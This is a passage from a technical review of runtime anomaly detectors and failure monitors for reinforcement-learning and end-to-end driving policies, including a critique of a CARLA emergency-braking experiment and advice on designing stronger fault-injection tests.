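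PEDM did better than DEXTER in tests with severe physical changes, such as a strong push on the cart or a much heavier body. In the pole-balancing task, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.90 for all five severe changes and raised an alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and it took at least 50 steps to raise an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the window DEXTER has to fill, and suggest running both detectors together.

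Their results also include a case like the lander's late alarms. When a strong force pushed a simulated arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, but with CUSUM it raised no alarm before the episode ended. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee a timely alarm, even with a different threshold rule.

DEEDEE did at least as well as DEXTER in the tests with patterned noise. Its average AUROC was about 5 points higher with noisy observations (0.86 against 0.81) and about 9 points higher with noisy states (0.79 against 0.70). In 20 tests with physical changes it was slightly worse, at 0.76 against 0.79. The average gain over all 44 tests is under 3 points, less than the 5 points *DEEDEE* claims. The paper also claims about 600 times less computation, but its table of running times covers only training, where DEEDEE was about 550 times faster. The table omits the time per decision, which is the relevant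 figure for use on a car's computer.

Some of these scores are surprisingly uniform. In a task where a robot pushes an object, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten tests, regardless of the type of fault and whether it was minor or severe. One possible explanation is the effect that the null baseline measures. The fault starts at a random step and lasts until the end of the episode, so late steps are more often anomalous than early ones. If the starting step is equally likely to fall anywhere, and time t runs from 0 to 1 over the episode, normal steps have density 2(1 − t) and anomalous steps have density 2t. A device that used only the step number as its score would then have an AUROC over all episodes of

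∫₀¹ 2t(2t − t²) dt = 5/6, or about 0.83.

This does not prove that DEEDEE merely tracks time, and the tests with patterned noise give more varied results. But ruling out that possibility would require a null baseline.

### Predicting violations instead of novelty

Novelty detectors miss crashes that a policy causes in familiar conditions. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a monitor on episodes they had labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor takes as input the value q(s, a) that the policy computes for each action.

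SMARLA first rounds these values and groups states that have the same rounded values for every action. In a simulated motorway task, this reduces 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. As the policy drives, SMARLA lists the groups the policy has visited. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The estimate is the average of the trees' predictions, and the disagreement among them gives a 95% confidence interval. In its most cautious setting, SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. The interval only measures how much the trees disagree, so it can be narrow even when all of them are wrong.

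Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor in 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. The results below use the cautious setting.

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Cart moves too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 |
| Weak car in a valley | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
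| Three-lane motorway | Collision with another car | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

The motorway is the only task with traffic, and the monitor did much worse there. It missed almost a third of the collisions, and, going by the combined counts, more than half of its alarms were false. The paper reports an average warning of 44.6% of the episode, which is only about three decisions, and the shortest warning was one decision. Whether a fallback can use such a short warning depends on the car's speed and the time between decisions, as in the earlier braking examples.

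SMARLA also needs many examples of failure. Training the motorway monitor used 4,000 episodes, 222 of them unsafe, which is feasible only in a simulator. Like MDX, SMARLA would miss hot brakes that leave the policy's inputs unchanged. When the policy reaches a group of states absent from the monitor's training, SMARLA ignores it, although Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping as an alternative. A novelty detector could cover some of these cases.

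The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the policy crashes. The motorway policy crashed in 59 of 1,000 episodes. If a better policy crashed in one of 1,000, and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in 70 would be correct.

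## The emergency-braking experiment in CARLA and how to build a stronger test

Gardille and Ahmad call detection a prerequisite for deep RL in safety-critical systems, and they built a detector and tried it on a car in CARLA. The task is closer to driving than landing a spacecraft or balancing a pole is, because the car has a camera, an engine and an obstacle to stop for. But their account is two pages long and covers only one scenario and two changes to it.

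### Testing whether the errors average to zero

Every 0.1 seconds, the policy receives the car's speed and distance to the obstacle, then brakes or accelerates. A ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, estimates the distance from the camera image. CARLA takes a moment to turn an accelerate command into acceleration, so the same speed, distance and action can lead to different results depending on earlier commands that have not yet taken effect. Gardille and Ahmad therefore add recent distances, speeds and actions to the state. The reward rises when the car holds a steady speed near a target speed and drops sharply when it hits the obstacle. Gardille and Ahmad trained the policy in clear midday weather with Soft Actor-Critic, a deep RL algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value.

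For the detector, they trained a network M to predict the next state from the present state and action. The residual is

D = M(s, a) − s′,

where s′ is the state that actually followed. In the training conditions, the residuals should scatter around zero. If the engine is stronger than before, the car keeps gaining more speed than M predicts, so the residuals lean to one side. To measure the lean, the detector averages T residuals and computes

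t = D̄ / (σ̂ / √T),

where D̄ is the average and σ̂ the standard deviation. This is Student's t-test, which asks how often chance alone would produce an average so far from zero.

Suppose the accelerate command normally adds 0.30 metres per second in each step, and a stronger engine adds 0.33. The residual averages −0.03. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.08, the average of 50 of them has a standard error of 0.08/√50, or 0.011, and t is −2.65. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero only about 1% of the time.

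Residuals are noisier in some situations than in others. A hard start, for instance, may be much less predictable than steady cruising. Gardille and Ahmad therefore train a second network, g, to predict the standard deviation from the state and action, and use its output in place of σ̂. They train g on separate recordings, which is sensible because M makes smaller errors on its own training data than on new data. The simplest way to use g is to divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation before averaging. An error of 0.1 metres per second then counts for more in steady cruising than in a hard start.

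PEDM scores only its closest prediction, so it can miss a small bias in noisy readings. The t-test averages signed errors, which cancels the noise but keeps the bias, so it is well suited to detecting a slight, lasting change in the engine.

### A stronger engine and a rainy sunset

Gardille and Ahmad made two changes, each large enough that the trained policy sometimes hit the obstacle. One increased the car's acceleration by 10%. The other changed the weather to heavy rain at sunset, which made the ResNet18 overestimate the distance. The AUROC was 0.82 for the acceleration change and 0.93 for the weather change. They also report that the tests can be considered significant with more than 50 samples, and that dividing by the predicted spread made the test more sensitive to subtle changes.

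The paper claims a low false-positive rate but gives no figure. The AUROCs allow a rough estimate. If normal and anomalous scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.82 puts their means 1.3 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.93 puts them 2.1 apart. The table shows how two thresholds would perform under these assumptions.

| | Engine (AUROC 0.82) | Weather (AUROC 0.93) |
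|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalous samples caught when 1% of normal samples raise an alarm | 15% | 41% |
| Share of normal samples that raise an alarm when 95% of anomalous ones are caught | 64% | 33% |

The real scores may not follow a normal distribution, and Gardille and Ahmad do not say whether a sample is a single step or an average over many. If it is a single step, averaging would improve all four figures. The paper does not report detection delays, the number of episodes or how often the car collided, so nobody can calculate how many collisions an alarm would have prevented.

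### What fifty samples can show

Fifty samples at 0.1-second intervals take 5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres. This delay matters less for the engine than for a sudden failure, because the engine is too strong from the start of the trip and the detector can collect evidence long before the first obstacle. But if spray blinds the camera 40 metres from a pedestrian, the detector has only the 17 steps calculated earlier.

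Even for the engine, 50 independent samples are few, because a bias of about 0.36 standard deviations would reach the 1% significance level only half the time. The slightly larger bias in the example above would reach it 95% of the time with about 127 samples. The samples must come from steps in which the car accelerates, because a stronger engine changes nothing while the car brakes. At 3.3 metres per second squared, the car reaches 50 km/h after 42 steps, so the detector would have to combine evidence from several starts.

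The calculation also assumes independent residuals. If each residual is half the previous one plus fresh noise, as in the earlier CUSUM example, 50 samples give only as much information about the mean as about 17 independent ones. If the developer corrects the test for this correlation, the bias has to be 0.63 standard deviations for the test to detect it half the time at the 1% level. An uncorrected test raises a false alarm in about 14% of normal windows instead of 1%. With one test every 5 seconds, that is about 99 false alarms an hour, compared with 7 for independent samples.

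A longer window has the opposite problem, because M is never perfectly accurate and its residuals will not average exactly zero even in a healthy car. With 5,000 independent samples, a little over eight minutes of driving, a bias of 0.036 standard deviations reaches the 1% significance level half the time. A small error in M could produce that bias on a road where the car brakes a bit more often than in the training recordings. The developer therefore needs a threshold for the size of the bias as well as for its statistical significance.

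If the detector recomputes t after every step over a growing window and raises an alarm the first time t passes the 1% level, it will eventually raise a false alarm in every healthy car. CUSUM avoids this problem, but it takes about 23 seconds on average to detect a bias of 0.36 standard deviations under the earlier limit of one false alarm in 100 hours.

### Faults that cancel out

The test averages signed errors, so it misses changes whose effects cancel out. Suppose a car's engine and brakes both become 10% stronger. The car gains more speed than predicted when it accelerates and loses more than predicted when it brakes. Over a trip that begins and ends at a standstill, the two kinds of error largely cancel. Separate averages for accelerating and braking steps would reveal both errors. Random noise on the speed reading also averages to zero, so detecting it requires a second test of whether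 the squared residuals have grown.

Whether the residuals reveal a camera error depends on how the error varies with distance. At 50 km/h, the gap to a standing obstacle shrinks by 1.39 metres per step. If rain makes the ResNet18 overestimate every distance by 20%, the gap appears to shrink by 1.67 metres, and a network that predicts the change from the car's speed is off by 0.28 metres at every step. If the ResNet18 instead adds 10 metres to every distance, the residuals soon return to normal, as they did after the 20-metre jump discussed earlier. Gardille and Ahmad do not describe how the overestimate varied with distance, so an AUROC of 0.93 for one rainy sunset is weak evidence that the method would detect other camera errors.

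### Earlier and later work on changed dynamics

Danesh and Fern presented a method for detecting drifts in an environment's dynamics in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, two years before Gardille and Ahmad wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had developed one explicitly for this purpose. Like Gardille and Ahmad's detector, theirs compares predictions with observations, but it predicts from past observations without using the action. Its recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier inputs and predicts a range of possible next values. The faults they tested included changed engine power in the lunar lander, which is close to Gardille and Ahmad's first change.

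Danesh and Fern tested four prediction models on seven tasks. In every task the average AUROC was higher for faulty sensors (0.92 to 0.96) than for changed dynamics (0.77 to 0.83), and Gardille and Ahmad's 0.93 and 0.82 follow the same pattern. Danesh and Fern also report detection delay and false-alarm rate, which the CARLA experiment omits. When the lander's dynamics changed, their recurrent network raised an alarm after 6.7 steps on average, with false alarms in 8% of normal steps. Random alarms in 8% of steps would give an average delay of about 12 steps, so much of the network's apparent speed may come from false alarms. Danesh and Fern say that the false-alarm rate must fall by orders of magnitude for practical use.

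Gardille and Ahmad planned to try their method on the 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro and to develop a runtime monitor, but they do not appear to have published either. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) has since tested a similar idea much more thoroughly, comparing fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. One of the detectors, ACTI-Forward, uses a single network trained to predict how the state will change, and calculates how improbable the actual change was. It then measures how far this value lies from what is normal at that point in the episode and averages the absolute deviation over the last 20 steps, so that opposite deviations do not cancel.

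The full version, ACTI, adds a second network that predicts backwards from the next state to the previous one. It had the highest average AUROC of all fifteen detectors, at 0.958, and flagged 12.8% of normal steps at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous ones. But the backward network did not measurably improve AUROC, and the simpler ACTI-Forward raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward. Averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring each step alone added 0.040 to the AUROC for faults of medium severity, which supports Gardille and Ahmad's decision to average.

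Results also depend on how carefully researchers make the comparison. In a pilot with one policy and no matched clean runs, Mittag and colleagues found that giving the detector the action raised its AUROC by about 0.09. With matched runs and ten policies per task, the gain fell to 0.010. Eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to find faults in recordings that contained none. Gardille and Ahmad describe a single policy and no matched runs, so their figures could be inflated in the same way.

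### What a tester can change in CARLA

CARLA's existing settings allow a stronger version of the braking experiment. Its weather settings include cloudiness, precipitation and precipitation deposits (water that collects on the road), each on a scale from 0 to 100. The source code also lists wetness, wind, dust, several properties of fog, and the height and direction of the sun. By default there is no rain or fog and the sun is 75 degrees above the horizon, so a rainy sunset changes at least two settings at once. To find out which one causes errors in the distance estimate, a tester has to vary them one at a time.

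None of these weather settings directly specifies the road's grip. A tester who wants a slippery road should therefore measure the stopping distance in dry and rainy weather, and set the tyre friction directly if the two distances are the same. CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* tutorial shows how to set the friction of each wheel from a script. The script can also change the car's mass, air resistance, gear-change time and torque curve (the engine's turning force at each speed). A newer list of CARLA settings includes maximum torque and "brake effect", a natural choice for simulating hot brakes.

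Delavari and colleagues report that testers can adjust each sensor's internal parameters and its position on the car. Tilting a camera by two degrees, for example, imitates a mount knocked out of alignment. CARLA also provides the true positions of objects, so testers can compare the true distance with the estimated distance at every step and tell a perception error from a bad braking decision.

The CARLA version matters more for its dynamics than for its graphics. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) concentrates on better graphics, but the release notes reproduced in *github carla-simulator/carla 0.10.0* also list a switch from the PhysX physics engine to Chaos. A network that has learned how cars respond in version 0.9.16 may therefore make systematic errors in 0.10.0 even when the car is working normally. After such a change, the developer should record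 new normal data and retrain the detector. The new version also has a town with potholes, speed bumps and uneven roads, which is useful for measuring false alarms in a detector trained only on smooth roads.

### Making two runs identical until the fault

Matched clean runs need a simulator that repeats an episode exactly, which CARLA does not do by default. The length of each time step varies with how long the computer takes to compute it, and CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* warns that such runs are not repeatable. Variable steps would also spoil the engine test. If a step lasts 0.11 seconds instead of 0.10, the car gains 10% more speed in that step, which looks the same as the fault that Gardille and Ahmad introduced. They describe a 0.1-second step, which suggests that they fixed its length.

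To get repeatable runs, the tester fixes the time step and switches on synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the controller before each step. According to CVC's *New version of CARLA released* (2021), version 0.9.12 made the physics fully deterministic in this mode. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year* (2020) explains that the Traffic Manager, which drives the other cars, repeats its behaviour exactly if the tester gives it a fixed seed and runs both it and the simulated world in synchronous mode. The tester also needs to fix the seeds for the policy and any added noise.

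With the default settings, a simulation step in CARLA can be at most 0.1 seconds long. CARLA divides each step into physics substeps, by default at most ten of 0.01 seconds, and CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* requires the full step to be no longer than the substeps combined. A tester can stay below this limit by running the simulator at 0.05 seconds and letting the policy decide at every other step.

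Before using the pairs, the tester should check that both runs are numerically identical until the fault begins. If they differ before then, something is still random. The tester should also compute a null baseline from two clean runs, and its AUROC should be 0.5.

### Choosing the faults before running the detector

The next table lists seven suggested changes for the braking test. The right-hand column gives the quantity for grading the severity of each change, because a CARLA setting is a poor measure of it. For example, 10% more torque may not produce 10% more acceleration, because air resistance and gear changes also affect acceleration.

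| Change | Setting in CARLA | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger engine | Torque curve | Time from standstill to 50 km/h |
| Hot brakes | Brake effect | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
| Worn tyres | Friction of each wheel | Stopping distance in hard and in gentle braking |
| Heavy load | Mass | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
| Rain or fog | Precipitation, deposits, fog density | Error in the estimated distance |
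| Knocked camera | Angle of the mount | Error in the estimated distance |
| Harmless novelty | Unfamiliar car model or building | None: the collision rate should not change |

Each change except the last needs several levels. For the brakes, stopping distances could be 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% longer than normal. A hard stop from 50 km/h, which normally takes 14 metres, would then take 14.7, 15.4, 17.5, 21 and 28 metres. The mildest level tests whether the detector raises alarms about brakes that are still safe. Danesh and Fern left out faults that made their policies fail almost immediately, since a crash is easy to detect and the purpose is to raise an alarm before it.

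The tester should fix these levels before running any detector. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a level at which their favoured detector happens to do well. For this reason, Mittag and colleagues set their levels from the effect on the environment alone. They also warn that a larger setting does not always have a larger effect, which is another reason to measure stopping distances.

All the faults should occur while the policy is driving, because the harm in the braking test comes from how the policy responds to a wrong distance. The earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues used edited recordings instead.

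### A worked example with 400 trips

Suppose a tester prepares 400 half-minute trips, each with a different seed and a randomly placed obstacle, and sets the brake effect to increase the stopping distance by 50%. The policy hits the obstacle in 100 trips but in none of the matched clean runs. These numbers are invented.

For each collision, the tester looks for the last moment at which the fallback, full braking with the same weak brakes, would have prevented it. Replaying the trip from every moment in the last 5 seconds would take 50 runs. If braking earlier never makes the outcome worse, the tester can find the moment in six runs by trying the middle of the interval, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. Suppose the fallback could have prevented 80 of the 100 collisions, and the detector raised its first alarm early enough in 68 of those 80 but also raised an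 alarm in 20 of the 400 clean runs.

The true rates could be higher or lower than these counts suggest. For a share p observed in n independent trips, the Wilson formula gives the 95% confidence interval

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with weak brakes | 100 of 400 | 25% | 21–29% |
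| Collisions that the fallback could prevent | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Preventable collisions with an alarm in time | 68 of 80 | 85% | 76–91% |
| Clean trips with an alarm | 20 of 400 | 5% | 3–8% |

With only 40 trips, the tester might have found 8 preventable collisions and 7 timely alarms, a rate of 88% with an interval from 53% to 98%. To narrow the interval to about five points on either side of 85%, the tester needs about 200 preventable collisions, and therefore about 1,000 trips with this fault. One clean run can serve as the match for every fault tested with the same seed, so the tester needs fewer clean runs than faulty ones.

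The 5% in the last row amounts to six false alarms an hour, because 400 half-minute trips are only 3.3 hours of driving. Even if the detector had raised no false alarms, 3.3 hours would only show that the rate is below about 0.9 an hour.

A car whose stopping distance is 50% longer has lost a third of its braking force and should go to a garage whether or not it hit anything on that trip. An alarm in one of the 300 trips with weak brakes and no collision may therefore be useful, although Haider and colleagues would count it as false. Their approach makes sense for a robot arm that finishes its task and starts again. Alarms about 5% weaker brakes or an unfamiliar building are better evidence that the detector is too sensitive.

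If the tester compares two detectors on the same trips, only the trips on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the first detector catches 68 of the 80 collisions in time and the second catches 60, with 12 caught only by the first and 4 only by the second. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the first detector's lead is not conclusive.

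All these intervals describe one frozen policy, which is what a developer about to release that policy needs. A researcher who claims that one type of detector is better than another has to train several policies and count each as one result, because another policy may drive differently and give the detector different evidence. If the share of timely alarms had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across ten policies, the average would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, however many trips each policy made.

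### Searching for failures nobody listed

A tester has to think of every fault in the table of changes, and the same is true of the situations in larger collections. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) presents 32 unusual situations written by hand for CARLA, including luggage falling from a car roof, a child chasing a ball from between parked cars, and a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Testers can repeat each situation exactly or vary the timing, the traffic density and the weather, which has nine settings. These situations would make good additions to the braking test, but the paper reports no results for a driving policy.

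A search program uses the result of each run to choose the conditions for the next. Suppose the policy hits the obstacle only when the rain, the height of the sun and the car's speed each lie in a particular tenth of their range. One random trip in 1,000 meets all three conditions, and there is a 61% chance that none of 500 random trips does. If the smallest gap between car and obstacle shrinks as each setting approaches its dangerous range, the search program can use near misses to tune one setting after another, and trying ten values of each takes only 30 runs. If the gap doesn't shrink until all three settings are in their dangerous ranges, the search is no better than random trips.

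STARLA applies this idea to deep RL policies. It comes from Zolfagharian's 2024 thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, which also covers the SMARLA monitor. STARLA starts with a set of recorded episodes and improves it with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the most promising episodes, alters them and recombines parts of different ones. A random forest estimates how likely an episode is to contain a failure, which saves simulation time. To recombine two episodes, STARLA groups similar states and joins the episodes at a point where both pass through the same group. The joined episode may not be possible in the simulator, so STARLA reruns the final candidates.

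Zolfagharian separates functional faults, in which the policy reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little reward. A car that ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner may earn a high reward, so a search that looks only for low rewards could miss it. The distinction matters for MDPFuzz, another search tool, which alters the starting conditions and keeps those that lower the total reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second RL agent to control disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It rewards that agent for causing a failure with disturbances that are as probable as possible, which favours failures that could plausibly happen on the road.

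Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on the pole-balancing task and the weak car in a valley, not in CARLA. For driving simulators such as CARLA, Čávojský and colleagues cite a method that represents a scene as a graph of objects and their relations, changes the graph to create dangerous situations, and reaches a prediction accuracy of 89.9%. This figure is hard to interpret as evidence of how well the method searches for dangerous situations, because if one scene in 1,000 were dangerous, a network that called every scene safe would be 99.9% accurate. It would be more useful to report how many different collisions the method finds in 1,000 runs and how many are found in 1,000 random runs.

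To test a detector, the tester can search for trips that end in a preventable collision while the anomaly score stays low. The search would minimise both the gap to the obstacle and the peak score. In the braking test, it might find the camera that adds 10 metres to every distance, provided the program can vary the camera's errors as well as the weather. A second search would find needless alarms by looking for high scores on trips where the car drives safely.

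The tester still needs the 400 random trips to estimate how often undetected collisions happen, and has to draw them from the conditions in which the car will drive. A search targets these collisions, so finding 30 in 1,000 runs does not mean that 3% of trips would end in one.

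## Experiments with complete driving policies in simulators

The car in Gardille and Ahmad's experiment had one obstacle to stop for, and its policy only braked or accelerated. A complete driving policy also steers, follows a route, obeys traffic lights and copes with other road users. It typically turns camera images into a planned path for the next few seconds, which a simple tracking controller then follows. A detector can therefore examine the images, the path, or the numbers inside the network.

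Most policies in these experiments learned by imitation. Developers trained each network on recorded driving until its plans resembled what the recorded driver did. This training uses no reward, and the network does not learn from its own crashes, so the results may not apply to a controller trained by deep RL.

### From unusual images to examples of failure

SelfOracle (2020) and DeepGuard (2021) predicted misbehaviour from an autoencoder's error in reconstructing camera images. Both were tested in a simple driving simulator from the online school Udacity, on networks trained to imitate recorded steering.

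Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, adapted SelfOracle to AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real drives from camera recordings. They trained SelfOracle on about 126,000 images of normal driving and set its alarm threshold to flag about 5% of normal images. They tested it at 100 moments when a driving model had planned its next few seconds. Human annotators had judged nine of these plans unsafe. The simpler of SelfOracle's two autoencoders raised an alarm for three of the nine unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Random alarms at that rate would catch three or more of the nine about a fifth of the time. The other autoencoder caught none. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans, one autoencoder caught one plan and the other caught two.

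Yu and colleagues point out that SelfOracle might do better in its original setting. However, AlpaSim's images develop visible flaws when the car leaves the recorded path, which raises the autoencoder's error and should make bad driving easier to catch. Newer monitors mostly learn from examples of failure or check the planned path directly.

### A probe inside three driving networks

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor on failures. They used Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA with several towns and kinds of weather, and three policies trained by imitation: UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. Each policy drove the routes itself, and the researchers recorded its collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled every moment in the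 two seconds before such an event as dangerous. They used 132 routes to train the monitor, 44 to tune it and 44 to test it.

Inside each of these networks, separate lists of numbers represent each nearby road user, the car's own intended motion, and each piece of the road map. The monitor, which Liang and colleagues call a probe, computes a weighted sum ℓ of the numbers in each list. It learns one set of weights for road users, one for the car itself and one for the map. It then combines all N sums into

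g = ln( (1/N) · Σ exp(ℓ) ),

and converts g into a score between 0 and 1. The exponential gives the largest sums most of the influence. If nine elements of a scene have ℓ = −3 and one dangerous car has ℓ = 4, then g is 1.7 and the score is 0.85. A plain average of the ten sums would give a score of 0.09.

Liang and colleagues divide by N so that the score depends less on how many elements the scene contains, but harmless elements still lower it. With 99 harmless elements instead of nine, the same dangerous car gives a score of only 0.37, so a threshold that works on an empty road may be too high on a crowded street.

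The probe was compared with three monitors that do not use the network's internals. One measures how much the policy's recent plans and commands change from moment to moment. The other two estimate how much worse the current plan would be if the traffic were slightly different. The table compares the probe with the best of the three on each measure. The last two columns count only alarms within two seconds before a failure, and a missed failure counts as zero seconds of warning.

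| Policy | AUROC: probe / best rival | Failures with an alarm: probe / best rival | Average warning: probe / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 / 0.715 | 50% / 51% | 0.70 s / 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 / 0.751 | 73% / 57% | 1.12 s / 0.77 s |
| VAD | 0.853 / 0.810 | 71% / 74% | 1.23 s / 1.16 s |

The probe missed between a quarter and a half of the failures. For those it caught, it gave an average warning of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h that needs 14 metres to stop must start braking about a second before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle, so a typical successful warning is early enough in that case.

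The alarm columns are harder to interpret than they look. The threshold lets 5% of safe moments raise an alarm, and the simulator runs at 20 steps a second. Suppose a device raised an alarm at random in 5% of steps, with each step independent of the last. Over the 40 steps before a failure, it would raise at least one alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87,

and its average warning, with misses counted as zero, would be 1.2 seconds. That is a higher share of failures than the probe caught for any of the three policies. The random device would be useless, because it would also interrupt normal driving about once a second. The probe's alarms probably come in longer and rarer stretches, but the share of flagged steps does not reveal how many separate interruptions a passenger would notice. The step-by-step results are better evidence that the probe has learned something. At the same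 threshold it flagged 30% to 56% of dangerous steps, where random alarms would flag 5%.

The policies also failed very often, so a larger share of the alarms was correct than would be on the road, as with SMARLA's motorway monitor. About 8% of DriveTransformer's moments were dangerous, meaning they came within two seconds of a failure. This estimate comes from a rival monitor that ranked the moments no better than chance. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.08, and for a random score that area equals the share of dangerous moments. At that share, roughly a third of the steps the probe flagged for DriveTransformer were dangerous. If failures were a thousand times rarer, only about one flagged step in 2,000 would be.

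Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for the table on the test routes themselves, which a developer could not do before deployment. They also ran the probes on new routes with thresholds fixed beforehand. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the probes raised false alarms at 2.7% to 6.4% of safe moments and gave warning of 69% to 72% of failures. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, the share of failures they detected fell to between 50% and 68%. The results from these 20 routes rest on very few events. The reported shares match 13 of 19 failures for DriveTransformer and 11 of 17 for VAD, which would mean that the two policies failed on 19 and 17 of the 20 routes.

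The probe relied mostly on the numbers that describe the car's own intended motion. When Liang and colleagues removed them from DriveTransformer's finished probe, the share of failures it warned about fell from 68% to 41% on the new Bench2Drive routes. Removing the map made almost no difference. A monitor might therefore do nearly as well using only the planned path and the car's speed, which are available without access to the network's internals.

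### Whether a monitor needs the network's internals

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this idea on VAD in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained one monitor on 512 numbers from inside the network and another on only 24 numbers: nine for the car's motion, three for the navigation command (such as "turn left") and twelve for the six points of the planned path. Both were small neural networks trained on the same examples of failure. A third monitor used both sets of numbers.

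A moment counted as a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The monitor with the internals reached an AUROC of 0.868, and the one with 24 numbers reached 0.924. The combined monitor reached 0.917, so adding the internals brought no measurable gain. The same approach gave a similar result for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of lanes from camera images, with 0.780 from its internals and 0.825 from the finished map.

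This "failure" was a disagreement with a human driver and was not necessarily dangerous. Advani and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Such a test is open-loop, meaning that the plan never moves the car and so cannot cause a crash. If the human drove at 10 metres per second and VAD planned the same route at 8, the six points would be 1 to 6 metres behind the human, 3.5 metres on average, and the moment would count as a failure even if the slower plan was safer. Such differences in speed or timing were common. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human driver, but only about 31% were more than 1 metre to the side.

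The example also suggests why the car's speed is so informative. A plan that is 20% too slow misses the human's path by an average of 3.5 metres at 10 metres per second, but by only 1.75 metres at 5 metres per second. The monitor can predict many of these failures from the speed alone, without detecting anything wrong with the plan.

To measure safety more directly, Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two physical hazards whose labels depended on information missing from the 24 numbers. For plans that crossed the edge of the road where the human had not, the AUROC was 0.780 with the internals, 0.818 with the 24 numbers and 0.802 with both. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, it was 0.705 with the internals and 0.703 with the 24 numbers. Neither monitor was good at predicting these close encounters, which were the outcome most similar to a collision in these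 tests.

The audit also tested whether novelty detectors could predict moments when VAD's plan was far from the human's path or would cause a collision that the human avoided. A detector based on image features scored 0.500, which is chance, and one based on the network's top-down view of the scene scored 0.526. These moments all came from the recorded dataset, with no faults or unusual situations added deliberately. The result still supports the earlier distinction between unusual and dangerous situations, since VAD planned badly about as often in ordinary scenes as in unusual ones.

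A monitor can also achieve a high overall AUROC by identifying the type of manoeuvre. When failure was defined as a planned path pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human's, the navigation command alone achieved an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, all the monitors were close to chance.

The audit covers two networks and fairly simple monitors, so it does not prove that internals never help, but it does raise the standard for claiming that they do. Liang and colleagues trained their probe on labelled failures but compared it with methods that rely on hand-designed risk scores, so their result may reflect the training on failures more than the access to internals. A fairer comparison would be with a monitor trained on the same Bench2Drive failures but given only the car's motion, command and plan. If that monitor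 matched the probe, an outside tester or an authority could build an equally good one from driving logs, without the developer's network.

### Scoring trajectories with a learned reward

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for bad driving in a record of the car's sensor readings and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward that would explain a set of driving examples.

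They worked in MetaDrive, a simulator that is faster and less detailed than CARLA. The driving came from what they call an expert policy, to which they added different amounts of random noise. Less noise should mean better driving, which gave them a ranking without any human labels. A network then learned to give each moment a reward r, so that the better of two trajectories usually has the higher total:

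P(B is better than A) = exp(Σ r in B) / ( exp(Σ r in A) + exp(Σ r in B) ).

DistilBERT, a language model adapted to read driving data instead of words, receives the observations, actions and rewards of each trajectory. It learns to predict whether the trajectory will end in a crash or off the road. During training it often gets only the opening part of a trajectory that ended badly, so it has to learn early signs of trouble.

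The test used over 14,000 simulated trajectories. Trajectories were labelled anomalous under written rules if the vehicle zigzagged, braked suddenly, turned suddenly, straddled lanes or changed lanes often, or followed too closely. Bastola and colleagues cut off the last steps of each trajectory so that the detector could not simply recognise the crash. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 90% of the anomalous trajectories, and 75% of its alarms were correct.

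Given the published accuracy of 83%, about 44% of the trajectories must have been anomalous, and the detector must have raised an alarm for about 23% of the normal ones. The labels are only a rough guide to danger. The limit for a sudden turn, for instance, comes from a study of when passengers report discomfort.

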